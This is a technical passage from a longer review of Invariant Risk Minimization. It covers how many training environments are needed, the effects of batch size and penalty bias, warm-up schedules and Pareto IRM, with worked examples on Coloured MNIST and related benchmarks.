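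A second experiment kept the colour flip rates at 0.1 and 0.2 but varied the label noise between environments, so the link between digit and label was no longer exactly invariant either. With a label-noise gap of 0.05, IRMv1 reached 70.4% accuracy at test time, compared with 66.2% with no gap. At a gap of 0.1, where digit and colour varied equally, its accuracy was close to 50%, and at larger gaps it fell towards ERM's. IRMv1 thus relied more on whichever feature varied less, even though colour was the better predictor in training. This is encouraging for real data, where exact invariance is unlikely, but the task has only one spurious feature and about 25,000 images in each environment.

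### More environments than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out what happens with many spurious features in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same frequencies everywhere, and the features follow normal distributions around means that depend on it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e).$$

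The mean and variance of the invariant features $z_c$ are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious, or "environmental", features $z_e$ vary. The model's input is only $x$, a mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$ from which one could in principle recover both. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited data to separate faults in the objective from sampling error.

If $f$ and the representation are linear, whether IRM succeeds depends on the number of environments $E$ and the number of spurious features $d_e$. When $E > d_e$, every representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero head ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. When $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so minimising the IRM objective gives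 the wrong solution.

With two environments and three spurious features, the constraint can accept a representation that uses only spurious features. Suppose all variances are 1, the two labels are equally common, and there is a single invariant feature with mean 1. The spurious means are $(1,0,1)$ in the first environment and $(0,1,1)$ in the second. The first two spurious features swap roles, but their sum and the third feature each have the same distribution in both environments. If a representation passes on only this sum and the third feature, the same head is optimal in both environments, so the constraint accepts it.

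This purely spurious predictor is 89.0% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone. Using both gives 94.3%, so IRM selects the combination. ERM finds the same predictor because the two environments are mirror images. In a test environment where the spurious means are the negative of their training average, $(-0.5,-0.5,-1)$, the combined predictor's accuracy falls to 37.6%.

In general, a weighted sum of the spurious features with weights $p$ passes as invariant here if $p\cdot\mu_1 = p\cdot\mu_2$. That is one equation in three unknowns, so a plane of solutions remains. Each further environment adds an equation, which leaves $d_e + 1 - E$ independent directions. (When the variances differ, the condition becomes $p\cdot\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ for a shared constant $\tilde\mu$, and the best coefficient is $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere.) Adding environments with means $(1,1,0)$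 and then $(-1,0,0)$ gives:

| Training environments | Spurious directions left | Best accuracy from these alone | Best accuracy with the invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 87.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 84.1% |

The second and third environments hardly reduce what a model can gain from spurious features, but the fourth removes the gain completely. The fourth must differ from the others in a new way, because an environment with means $(0.5,0.5,1)$, halfway between those of the first two, would add no new equation.

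Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that, under a mild condition on label balance, a purely spurious predictor beats the invariant predictor whenever its signal is stronger, relative to the noise, than that of the invariant features. In their numerical examples, it stayed ahead until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

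An earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues requires roughly $d - r + d/r$ environments, for $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$. That means seven environments instead of four in the example, and about as many environments as pixels for images. The condition also does not cover what happens with fewer. The newer threshold explains why two environments are enough for Coloured MNIST, whose only spurious feature is colour. Nobody knows how many spurious features photographs have, but the number probably exceeds the handful of environments in most datasets.

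### The non-linear result

With non-linear representations, counting equations no longer works. To build their predictor that reverts to ERM far from the training data, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew a ball around the spurious mean of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. Inside the balls the representation passes on only the invariant features, and outside them it passes on everything. The share of training examples outside is at most

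$$p_\epsilon = \exp\{-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\},$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls, and the gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this share.

With 100 spurious features of unit variance and $\epsilon = 2$, only about four training examples in a million lie outside. A typical example lies about 10 units from its own mean. If there are two training environments, and the test environment's spurious mean is at least 44 units from both training means and their mirror images, the predictor matches ERM on all but about one test example in 10,000. If the spurious correlations are also reversed and strong enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

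The theorem proves that a nearly optimal bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. The solution's penalty is tiny but not zero, so whether it beats the invariant predictor depends on $\lambda$ and on how much it reduces the loss outside the balls. The result also requires test inputs unlike any in training. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, all four combinations of digit group and colour occur in training, so there is no unseen region where the predictor could switch to colour. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM" in the non-linear setting, which is a stronger claim than an existence proof supports. Penalties that imitate unseen environments are designed to exclude such predictors.

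### Linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) examines these questions using three small problems. Each problem has five invariant and five spurious features and, by default, three environments of 10,000 examples each.

The first problem is the original IRM paper's regression task on causes and effects, with environments that differ in noise variance (0.1, 1.5 and 2). The second imitates the task of telling cows from camels. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of examples, depending on the environment, and the features that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the background. In the third, the invariant features separate two classes by a small margin, while the spurious features separate them by a large margin, in a direction that changes at random between environments. Each problem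 also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed random rotation mixes all the inputs.

Aubin and colleagues shuffled the spurious features across examples at test time, so only a model that ignores them can reach the lowest error. They measured that error with an "oracle" trained by ERM on shuffled data. They compared ERM and IRMv1 with AND-mask, which updates only the parameters whose gradients have the same sign in most environments, and inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises differences between the environments' gradients. The table gives their results on the unscrambled problems, averaged over the three environments.

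| Method | Regression (mean squared error) | Cows and camels (error rate) | Small margin (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 13.4 | 42% | 48% |
| IRMv1 | 11.2 | 45% | 49% |
| AND-mask | 10.6 | 44% | 34% |
| IGA | 17.5 | 45% | 47% |
| Oracle | 10.4 | 0% | 0% |

IRMv1 and AND-mask performed nearly as well as the oracle on the regression task, but no method did on the other two tasks. Tuning may explain part of this failure, because Aubin and colleagues chose hyperparameters on validation data that still contained the spurious correlations, and this favours models that use them.

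They then varied the number of environments from two to ten. On the small-margin task, IRMv1 and AND-mask approached the best possible error at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features. The task has the same form as Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, so this result directly confirms their threshold. On the scrambled version of the task, IRMv1 did equally well, but AND-mask did much worse.

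The threshold does not apply to the other two tasks. In the regression task, IRMv1 worked with only three environments, and adding spurious features did not worsen its performance. One likely reason is that the noise variance alone controls how all the spurious features change, whereas in the small-margin task each changes independently. In the cows and camels task, IRMv1 performed worse than ERM however many environments it had.

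### The amount of data and the kind of shift

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) found in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRMv1 can fail when each environment has too little data, even if there are more environments than spurious features. In these runs, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its predictions were not invariant.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, asked how much data IRM needs compared with ERM, and found that the answer depends on what changes between environments. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency but the expected label for a given input does not. ERM and IRM then approach the same solution and need about the same amount of data. The answer changes if a spurious feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM then remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes within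 a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right solution with

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. Here $\epsilon$ sets how much penalty they tolerate, $L'$ bounds the gradient of the loss, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate predictors and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. Halving the distance to the right solution therefore takes sixteen times as much data.

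The guarantee assumes that the correct predictor is among the candidates, that no candidate is close to zero, and that the environments differ enough. It also requires on the order of $n^p$ environments when the relationship is a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs. With ten inputs and a cubic relationship, that is on the order of a thousand environments. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof for the linear case. Ahuja and colleagues corrected the error, and their main findings did not change.

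Researchers tested the theory on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. IRM clearly beat ERM on the original, where colour is an effect of the label. When a hidden cause linked colour and label, IRM's error was 45%, which was better than ERM's 70% but only slightly better than guessing. Neither method was consistently better on the covariate-shift version, where the digit determines the label exactly and colour correlates with the label only because the researchers kept examples more often when the two matched.

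### When more environments do not help

The cows and camels task resembles this last version, since the animal's features completely determine the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed why extra environments cannot solve such tasks. Suppose the label equals an invariant bit $x_1$, and a spurious bit $x_2$ usually agrees with it. The rule "answer 1 if $x_1 + 0.5x_2 > 0.75$" is right for all four combinations of the two bits, so it has zero error in every training environment, however many there are, and satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error. But if $x_2$ takes the value 2 in a new environment, the rule wrongly answers 1 when $x_1$ is 0.

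What matters in such tasks is *support*, the range of feature values that occur. For linear regression, more than $2d$ sufficiently varied environments are enough for $d$ inputs, even if the features take new values at test time. For linear classification with fully informative invariant features, the 2021 paper proves three results:

- If a gap separates the classes in training and the invariant features can take new values at test time, no algorithm can guarantee success. Many boundaries fit in the gap, and the data cannot show which is correct.
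- If all combinations of feature values at test time also occur in training, both ERM and IRM succeed.
- If only the invariant features stay within their training range, both ERM and IRM fail.

For the third case, Ahuja and colleagues proposed an information bottleneck, which selects, among the accurate invariant predictors, the one whose output carries the least information, as measured by entropy. If the two bits above agree 90% of the time, passing on both takes 1.47 bits, while $x_1$ alone takes 1 bit with no loss of accuracy. In practice they add the variance of the model's output, times a weight, to the IRMv1 objective. The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance penalty, because on its own it discards the right features when they carry more information than a spurious shortcut.

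Their error rates on cows and camels show how little the number of environments helped:

| Method | 3 environments | 6 environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42% | 37% |
| IRMv1 | 45% | 46% |
| ERM with bottleneck | 0% | 2% |
| IRMv1 with bottleneck | 0% | 43% |

The bottleneck solved the task with three environments, but the method that combines it with the invariance penalty failed again with six. Ahuja and colleagues blamed poor tuning for a similar weakness on another dataset, where the penalty may have had too much weight relative to the bottleneck. The bottleneck did not help on the small-margin task with three environments, and that task needs more.

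### Bounds that apply to any learner

Two recent papers study how many environments any learning method needs, without assuming causal structure, normal distributions or invariant features. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the training environments are drawn at random from a distribution over environments, and that some available classifier has an acceptable error, say 30%, in all of them. The goal is to find a classifier whose error stays below a slightly higher limit in almost every new environment from the same distribution.

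The number of environments required is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the *domain shattering dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of environments for which, however one divides the set in two, some classifier does well on one part and badly on the other. This dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the margin between good and bad error and $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers, $d$ is one more than the number of inputs, so the worst case grows about as fast as Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. If all the environments are similar, the domain shattering dimension can be as low as 1.

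The upper bound comes from minimising the worst training error, which does not remove spurious correlations. This is consistent with the earlier results because the goal is weaker than IRM's. If the colour flip rate in Coloured MNIST always lay between 0.1 and 0.2, a classifier that used only colour would count as a success. The bound would not cover a flip rate of 0.9, because the distribution would never produce one.

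*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption that environments are drawn at random and lets an adversary choose both the training and the test environments. No number of training environments can then guarantee a low test error, because they could all be identical and the test environment very different. The paper therefore requires only that the learner do about as well in the test environment as the worst classifier that meets an error limit in every training environment. In Coloured MNIST, the digit rule and the colour rule both meet a limit of 25%, so the guarantee permits the colour rule's 90% test error. The only reason to prefer the digit rule is IRM's additional assumption that stable relationships are the ones that will persist.

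The 2026 paper also shows that a learner needs far fewer labelled examples if the comparison includes classifiers that fail in a small fraction of the training environments. The total number of examples then no longer grows with the number of environments. However, the number of environments needed still grows with the domain shattering dimension when they are drawn at random.

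## Batch size

Even with suitable environments and a sound penalty, the optimiser has to find a good solution. It makes many small updates to the network's weights, each based on the gradient of the training objective over a *batch* of examples. In *full-batch* training, the batch is the whole training set, so the gradient is exact, but each pass over the data (an *epoch*) gives only one update. In *small-batch* training, each update uses a random sample of the training set, which makes the gradient noisy but gives many updates per epoch.

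Ordinary deep learning mostly uses small batches, of perhaps 32 to 512 examples. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, linked the worse test results of large batches to *sharp minima*, where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. The loss surface for test data differs slightly from the one for training data, and a small shift does more harm where the surface is steep. Small batches tended to reach flat minima. The usual explanation is that noise in the gradient moves the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) also cites earlier work observing that small-batch training moves the weights further from their starting point.

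A rival explanation is that large batches do worse only because they allow fewer updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the difference.

### Seven methods at two batch sizes

Most work on IRM copied the original Coloured MNIST set-up, which used full batches. Zhang and colleagues compared a full batch of 50,000 images with batches of about 1,000 for seven methods. These were IRMv1, IRMv0, REx, Fishr, IRM-Game (which trains a separate classifier for each environment), and BIRM and SparseIRM (two variants meant for large networks). The table gives the average accuracy over 19 test environments and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments, both in per cent. SAM is the most successful of three remedies for large batches.

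| Method | Accuracy, full batch | Accuracy, full batch with SAM | Accuracy, small batches | Gap, full batch | Gap, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 | 67.79 | 68.33 | 3.43 | 2.04 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39 | 66.99 | 68.37 | 4.69 | 1.32 |
| IRM-Game | 65.69 | 66.23 | 67.73 | 8.75 | 1.67 |
| REx | 67.42 | 67.82 | 68.42 | 3.76 | 1.65 |
| BIRM | 67.93 | 68.32 | 68.71 | 3.81 | 1.35 |
| SparseIRM | 67.72 | 68.13 | 68.81 | 3.65 | 1.72 |
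| Fishr | 67.88 | 68.11 | 68.69 | 4.37 | 2.13 |
| Average | 67.02 | 67.63 | 68.44 | 4.64 | 1.70 |

Every method improved with small batches. The average gain of 1.4 points is well above the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, but less than a quarter of what was needed to match a greyscale model, which scored 73.4%. The accuracy gap fell by almost two thirds. On Coloured Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with pictures of clothing, average accuracy similarly rose from 67.2% to 68.5%, and the gap fell from 3.6 to 1.5 points.

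With full batches, 2.5 points separated the best method from the worst, and IRMv0 came last. With small batches, IRMv0 gained three points, and all the methods except IRM-Game were within half a point of one another. A researcher who compared the methods only with full batches could easily have dismissed IRMv0.

Fishr's full-batch accuracy is uncertain. It is reported as 67.88% in the comparison with the large-batch remedies, 67.49% in the comparison that reports accuracy gaps, and 67.05% in a figure caption. Its gain from small batches is therefore 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the figure used. Using 67.49% instead of 67.88% would lower the full-batch average only from 67.02% to 66.97%, but the discrepancies between Fishr's reported accuracies are as large as many of the differences between methods.

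### The large-batch remedies and the loss landscape

If full-batch training fails because it settles in sharp minima, techniques that help large batches elsewhere should help here too. Zhang and colleagues tried three:

- *Large-batch SGD* raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and adds a warm-up phase at the start of training. Average accuracy rose to 67.25%.
- *Layer-wise adaptive learning rates* scale each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights. Average accuracy rose to 67.34%.
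- *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) replaces the loss at the current weights with the worst loss within a small distance of them, so a sharp minimum no longer looks good. Average accuracy rose to 67.63%.

SAM helped all seven methods and produced about 40% of the gain that small batches did. This is some evidence that sharpness matters, since SAM targets it directly. The first remedy's weak result is harder to interpret. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recounts that on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the same recipe let batches of 8,192 match the accuracy of batches of 256 with a thirty-second of the updates. But 90 epochs on ImageNet at that batch size still give about 14,000 updates, whereas the standard full-batch schedule on Coloured MNIST has 500.

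Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around the final weights of two IRMv1 models, along two directions in weight space. The surface was flatter around the model trained with small batches. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence. The plots cover only one of the seven methods, and they show the loss on test data, whereas the theory concerns the training loss. The two models also differed in more than batch size.

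### Tuning and the number of updates

The full-batch runs used the hyperparameters of the original IRMv1 experiment, which the later methods had also adopted. For small batches, Zhang and colleagues tuned the penalty weight, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up, when the penalty has little effect. They kept the penalty weight at $10^6$ but shortened the warm-up from 190 epochs to 50 and the whole run from 500 to 200.

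Retuning for a new batch size is reasonable because the learning rate's effect varies with batch size, particularly with Adam, the usual optimiser on Coloured MNIST. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Wang and Aitchison (2024) explain in *Batch size invariant Adam* that the standard version averages the gradient over the batch before squaring it, so this estimate depends on how much noise the averaging has removed. The comparison is faulty because only one side was tuned. Full-batch IRMv0 ran with settings chosen for a different penalty, which could also explain why the ranking disappeared.

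The number of updates differed even more. A full-batch run makes one update per epoch, so 500 epochs give 500 updates. With batches of 1,024 from a pool of 50,000 images, an epoch has about 49 updates:

$$200 \times \frac{50{,}000}{1{,}024} \approx 9{,}800.$$

If each batch instead holds 1,024 images from each of the two environments, the total is about 4,900 updates. The small-batch models therefore received 10 to 20 times as many updates, although they made fewer passes over the data. After the warm-up the ratio is larger, because the small-batch models received roughly 3,700 or 7,300 updates and the others received 310.

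An effect of update count is easily mistaken for an effect of batch size. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) reports a regularity in loss curves that disappeared at a batch size of 8,192 and returned when training started with batches of 512, which added updates without adding data. The paper attributes the disappearance to the number of updates, not to large batches themselves.

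### How small batches change the penalty

A further possible cause is specific to IRM. For an ordinary loss, the average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data. The IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average, and squaring turns noise into a positive error. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the loss on example $k$ with respect to the fixed head, with mean $g_e$ and variance $s_e^2$ in environment $e$. For a batch of $B$ independent examples from that environment,

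$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} g_k\Big)^2\right] = g_e^2 + \frac{s_e^2}{B}.$$

The first term is the penalty that IRMv1 is meant to apply. The second term depends on the batch size and is zero when the batch is the whole training set, because there is then no sampling. Small-batch training with the plain squared gradient therefore minimises a different objective from the intended one.

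In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, the extra term can far exceed the loss once it is multiplied by the penalty weight. With half the squared error as the loss and 25% label noise, a predictor that outputs $c$ times the digit group has $s_e^2 = 0.75c^2$. The invariant predictor has $c = 0.5$, so its true penalty is zero and its extra term is $0.1875/B$, or about 0.00018 for $B = 1{,}024$. A penalty weight of $10^6$ raises this to about 180 in each environment, compared with a loss of 0.375.

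The extra term grows with the square of the output, so it pushes the model's outputs towards zero. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5 and no penalty, so without the extra term the invariant digit predictor has an objective 0.125 lower. With the extra term, the zero predictor has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 700. The digit predictor is still a local minimum, with $c$ just below 0.5, so a run that starts near it may end there.

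This calculation gives no reason to expect higher accuracy, because shrinking every output by the same factor leaves the predicted labels unchanged. The extra term also slightly favours colour, because it is smaller for features that predict the training labels better. For the same $c$, it averages $0.5c^2/B$ for colour and $0.75c^2/B$ for the digit. At this batch size, however, the true penalty on colour is far larger than the extra term. For the predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour, the true penalty is 0.0049 in each environment, about twenty times the extra term.

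The idea that the biased penalty contributed to Zhang and colleagues' results is therefore only a hypothesis, and it depends on which estimate their code used. The bias cannot explain all of the improvement, because IRM-Game has no gradient penalty and still gained two points, more than any other method except IRMv0.

### The two-batch estimate

The original IRM paper already contains a correction. Arjovsky and colleagues take two independent batches from the same environment and multiply their gradients instead of squaring one. If $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ are the two average derivatives, independence gives

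$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_1\,\hat g_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g_1]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_2] = g_e^2,$$

with no variance term. Their sample code shuffles each environment's examples, averages the derivative separately over the odd and even positions, and multiplies the results. The documentation of one software package, Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM*, likewise recommends splitting each batch into two.

The corrected estimate is unbiased but still noisy. For the invariant predictor above, splitting a batch of 1,024 into halves gives an estimate that averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.00037. At $\lambda = 10^6$, the penalty varies by several hundred from one batch to the next. It is also negative whenever the two halves' gradients have opposite signs. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026), which uses squared gradients for a different problem, describes the same bias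 and the same two-batch remedy. It notes that cutting off extreme values can stabilise training but introduces some bias.

### Evidence in the other direction

In an earlier experiment, larger batches generally made training with IRM and REx more stable and lowered the test loss. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, trained both methods at several batch sizes, with the same number of updates in every run. They used three versions of Coloured MNIST: the standard one, one in which the frequency of the digits differs between environments, and one in which the frequency of the labels does. For their main experiments, they used batches of 4,096 for IRM and REx but 256 for the other methods. They suspected that IRM and REx need larger batches because the penalties depend on a squared gradient or a variance, which is hard to estimate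 accurately from a small sample.

This result is evidence against the idea that gradient noise generally helps IRM, and it is consistent with the view that Zhang and colleagues' small-batch models benefited from extra updates. It is not conclusive, because with equal numbers of updates, the models trained with larger batches also processed more examples. Federici and colleagues also drew new colours and label noise each time they sampled an image, so their models had no fixed set of noisy labels to memorise.

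The two studies also used different metrics, cross-entropy in one and accuracy in the other. If the extra variance term makes models less confident without changing their answers, small batches could worsen cross-entropy but not accuracy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The closest later evidence comes from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which replaces the squared average gradient with the average of the squared gradients of single examples. In the formula above, this is the case $B = 1$, where the variance term is largest. An invariant predictor then has a positive penalty unless it is exactly right on every example. Accuracy on Coloured MNIST still rose from 64.7% with IRMv1 to 66.8% and 68.1% in two versions of the method. This suggests that accuracy can improve even with a large variance term, but both versions also changed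 how the penalty combines environments, which may explain the gain.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive test would be to train both full-batch and small-batch models for, say, 500 and 10,000 updates, with the same amount of tuning for each combination of batch size and update count. Coloured MNIST and its networks are small enough to make 10,000 full-batch updates practical. If the longer full-batch runs matched the small-batch ones, the number of updates would explain the gain. If they still fell short after tuning, gradient noise or the biased penalty would be the more likely cause.

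One could separate the effects of the bias and the noise by keeping small batches for the average loss but computing the penalty on the full training set. This removes the bias and leaves noise only in the loss gradient. The reverse test would add $s_e^2/B$ to the penalty in full-batch training, which introduces the bias without the noise. Small-batch runs with the two-batch estimate would show whether the original correction is enough in practice. Repeating the main comparison with plain gradient descent would check for an effect of Adam. Reporting test loss as well as accuracy would show whether the models had merely become less confident.

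No published study appears to have made this comparison for IRM, and full batches remain common. In 2025, *DivIL* and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* trained IRM on Coloured MNIST with batches of 25,000, the size of a whole training environment, for about 500 and 600 updates respectively.

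## Penalty weight, training schedule and starting features

The usual full-batch recipe for Coloured MNIST, which Zhang and colleagues trace to the original IRMv1, starts with a 190-epoch warm-up that has almost no penalty and amounts to ERM. The penalty weight $\lambda$ then rises to $10^6$ for the remaining 310 epochs.

A weight this large makes the ordinary loss almost irrelevant when the penalty comes on. In the two-bit version of the task, with half the squared error as the loss, the predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour has an average loss of about 0.26, but its small penalty becomes 4,900 in each environment when multiplied by $\lambda$. In effect, the network first learns features and then selects among them, so the result depends heavily on what it has learned by epoch 190.

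### Switching the penalty on too early or too late

A strong penalty from the start can stop learning, because a model that outputs zero for every input already satisfies it. Take a predictor that outputs $c$ times the digit group, with 25% label noise. Its IRMv1 objective in each environment is

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 c + \tfrac12 c^2 + \lambda\, c^2\big(c-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero at $c = 0$ and at the invariant predictor, $c = 0.5$, but positive in between. When $\lambda$ exceeds 16, the loss has a barrier between these two points. At $\lambda = 10^6$ the barrier is about 3,900 high, while the loss at $c = 0.5$ is 0.125 lower than at $c = 0$. Gradient descent that starts near zero stops at $c \approx 10^{-6}$.

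Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network whose inputs contain an invariant feature, a spurious feature and noise. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalties fall almost to zero while the network learns almost nothing about either feature, and adding more training environments does not help.

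ERM, by contrast, learns both features, though it learns the spurious feature faster if that feature predicts the training labels better. After an ERM warm-up, the penalty can therefore act on features the network has already learned. In the two-bit version, the ERM predictor gives the digit a weight of 0.29 and the colour a weight of 0.60. Its IRMv1 derivatives are $-0.042$ and $+0.042$ in the two environments, and a small step that reduces the penalty raises the digit's weight and lowers the colour's. Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that their network behaves the same way once the warm-up has converged.

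They also proved that if the model has barely learned the invariant feature during warm-up, the first penalised step shrinks it further. The two-bit version suggests that this depends on how far the model has learned the colour. When the digit's weight is zero, the penalty pushes it in the wrong direction if the colour's weight is 0.6 or less, but in the right direction if the colour's weight is 0.7, which is where ERM on colour alone would end.

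A warm-up can also last too long. As a network memorises its noisy training labels, the loss gradient on each example approaches zero, and so does the penalty, which is computed from those gradients. The penalty then does little to reduce the network's reliance on colour.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested how the length of an ERM warm-up affects nine methods, including IRMv1, REx and Fishr. They trained networks with ERM for 0 to 250 epochs, then applied each method at five penalty weights. All nine methods failed at every weight without a warm-up. When there was a warm-up, its length had no consistent effect on accuracy, and too long a warm-up could lower accuracy by more than 20%. No method matched the 72.1% of a network trained without colour, even though the researchers chose the best settings by test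 accuracy.

They then tested whether the penalties could keep a good solution. They started six methods from a network that had learned only the digit, at the largest penalty weight in their search, and test accuracy fell as training moved the network towards using colour. They suggested that the penalties were too weak or that the constraints had other, spurious solutions. For IRMv1, neither explanation holds in the two-bit version. At $\lambda = 100{,}000$ the colour's weight would drift only to about 0.001, and the spurious solutions that Kamath and colleagues found do not exist at 25% label noise. The drift on images probably has a cause that the two-bit version lacks, such as memorised labels.

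### Conflicting gradients and Pareto IRM

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the difficulty as a conflict between objectives. For several methods and a range of penalty weights, they found that the gradients of the loss and the penalty oppose each other, so a step that lowers one raises the other, and training has to settle on a trade-off. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution is better on one objective without being worse on another, and the *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto optimal trade-offs.

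Adding the penalty to the loss with a fixed weight $\lambda$ can miss good trade-offs. Suppose that only three models are possible: A has loss 0 and penalty 1, B has 0.6 for both, and C has loss 1 and penalty 0. All three are Pareto optimal. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and a lower one than C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.67, so no value of $\lambda$ selects B.

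In the low-noise failure cases, the invariant predictor is not on the Pareto front. With training environments $(0.1, 0.11)$ and $(0.1, 0.4)$, it has an average loss of 0.18 and no penalty, while the spurious solution has an average loss of 0.169 and also no penalty. A better optimiser cannot help, because the wrong predictor scores better on the objectives themselves.

Pareto IRM therefore changes both the objectives and the update. It has three objectives: the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the REx penalty, which is the variance of the losses across environments. In the two-bit version, one can check why the third objective helps. If a predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has a zero derivative in environment $e$, its loss there is

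$$\tfrac12\big(1 - w_1 a - w_2 b_e\big),$$

where $a$ and $b_e$ are again the correlations of digit and colour with the label. The losses can be equal in environments with different $b_e$ only if $w_2 = 0$, so the predictor must ignore colour. This argument needs the same label noise everywhere. In the regression example with one cause and one effect, the causal predictor has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the REx penalty counts against the right answer.

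Training has two phases:

1. In the *descent* phase, the network trains on the average loss alone, as in an ordinary warm-up.
2. In the *balance* phase, an existing solver sets new weights for the three objectives at every step. The researcher gives each objective $L_i$ a preference $p_i$, and the target is a Pareto-optimal solution at which all the products $p_iL_i$ are equal. The solver finds the direction that would bring the products closest to equality. It then weights the three gradients so that their sum follows that direction as closely as possible, without worsening the objective furthest from its target.

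The usual preferences were 1 for the loss, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for the REx penalty. The target is thus an IRMv1 penalty of one ten-billionth of the loss. To save computation, the solver can work from the gradients of the final classifier alone, and this version did at least as well on Coloured MNIST as the one that used the whole network. Test accuracies on the standard task and on the low-noise one, with environments $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$, were:

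| Method | Standard | Low noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and REx penalties, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Oracle without the colour cue | 72.2% | 86.5% |

REx alone achieves most of Pareto IRM's improvement over IRMv1 on the low-noise task. Pareto IRM improves on REx by less than a point on either task, which is within the variation between runs. Its advantage is clearer over the same penalties with fixed weights, which did worse than REx alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues searched over many warm-up lengths and fixed weights on the low-noise task and found no combination that beat Pareto IRM.

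They also tested Pareto IRM on six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of data with natural differences between environments. It had the best average rank of nine methods, 2.17, against 4.50 for ERM and 7.67 for IRMv1. On a dataset of online comments, its accuracy on the group it classified worst was 75.2%, against 66.3% for IRMv1 and 56.0% for ERM. It did worse than ERM on two datasets. The researchers still searched over a limited set of preferences in these experiments, so the method replaces the choice of $\lambda$ with a choice of preference, although results on the low-noise task were not very sensitive to it.

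### Building the features before applying the penalty

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou changed the starting features instead. If the penalty mostly selects among features the network already has, the warm-up should supply as many useful ones as possible. Their algorithm, also called Bonsai, does this in two stages.

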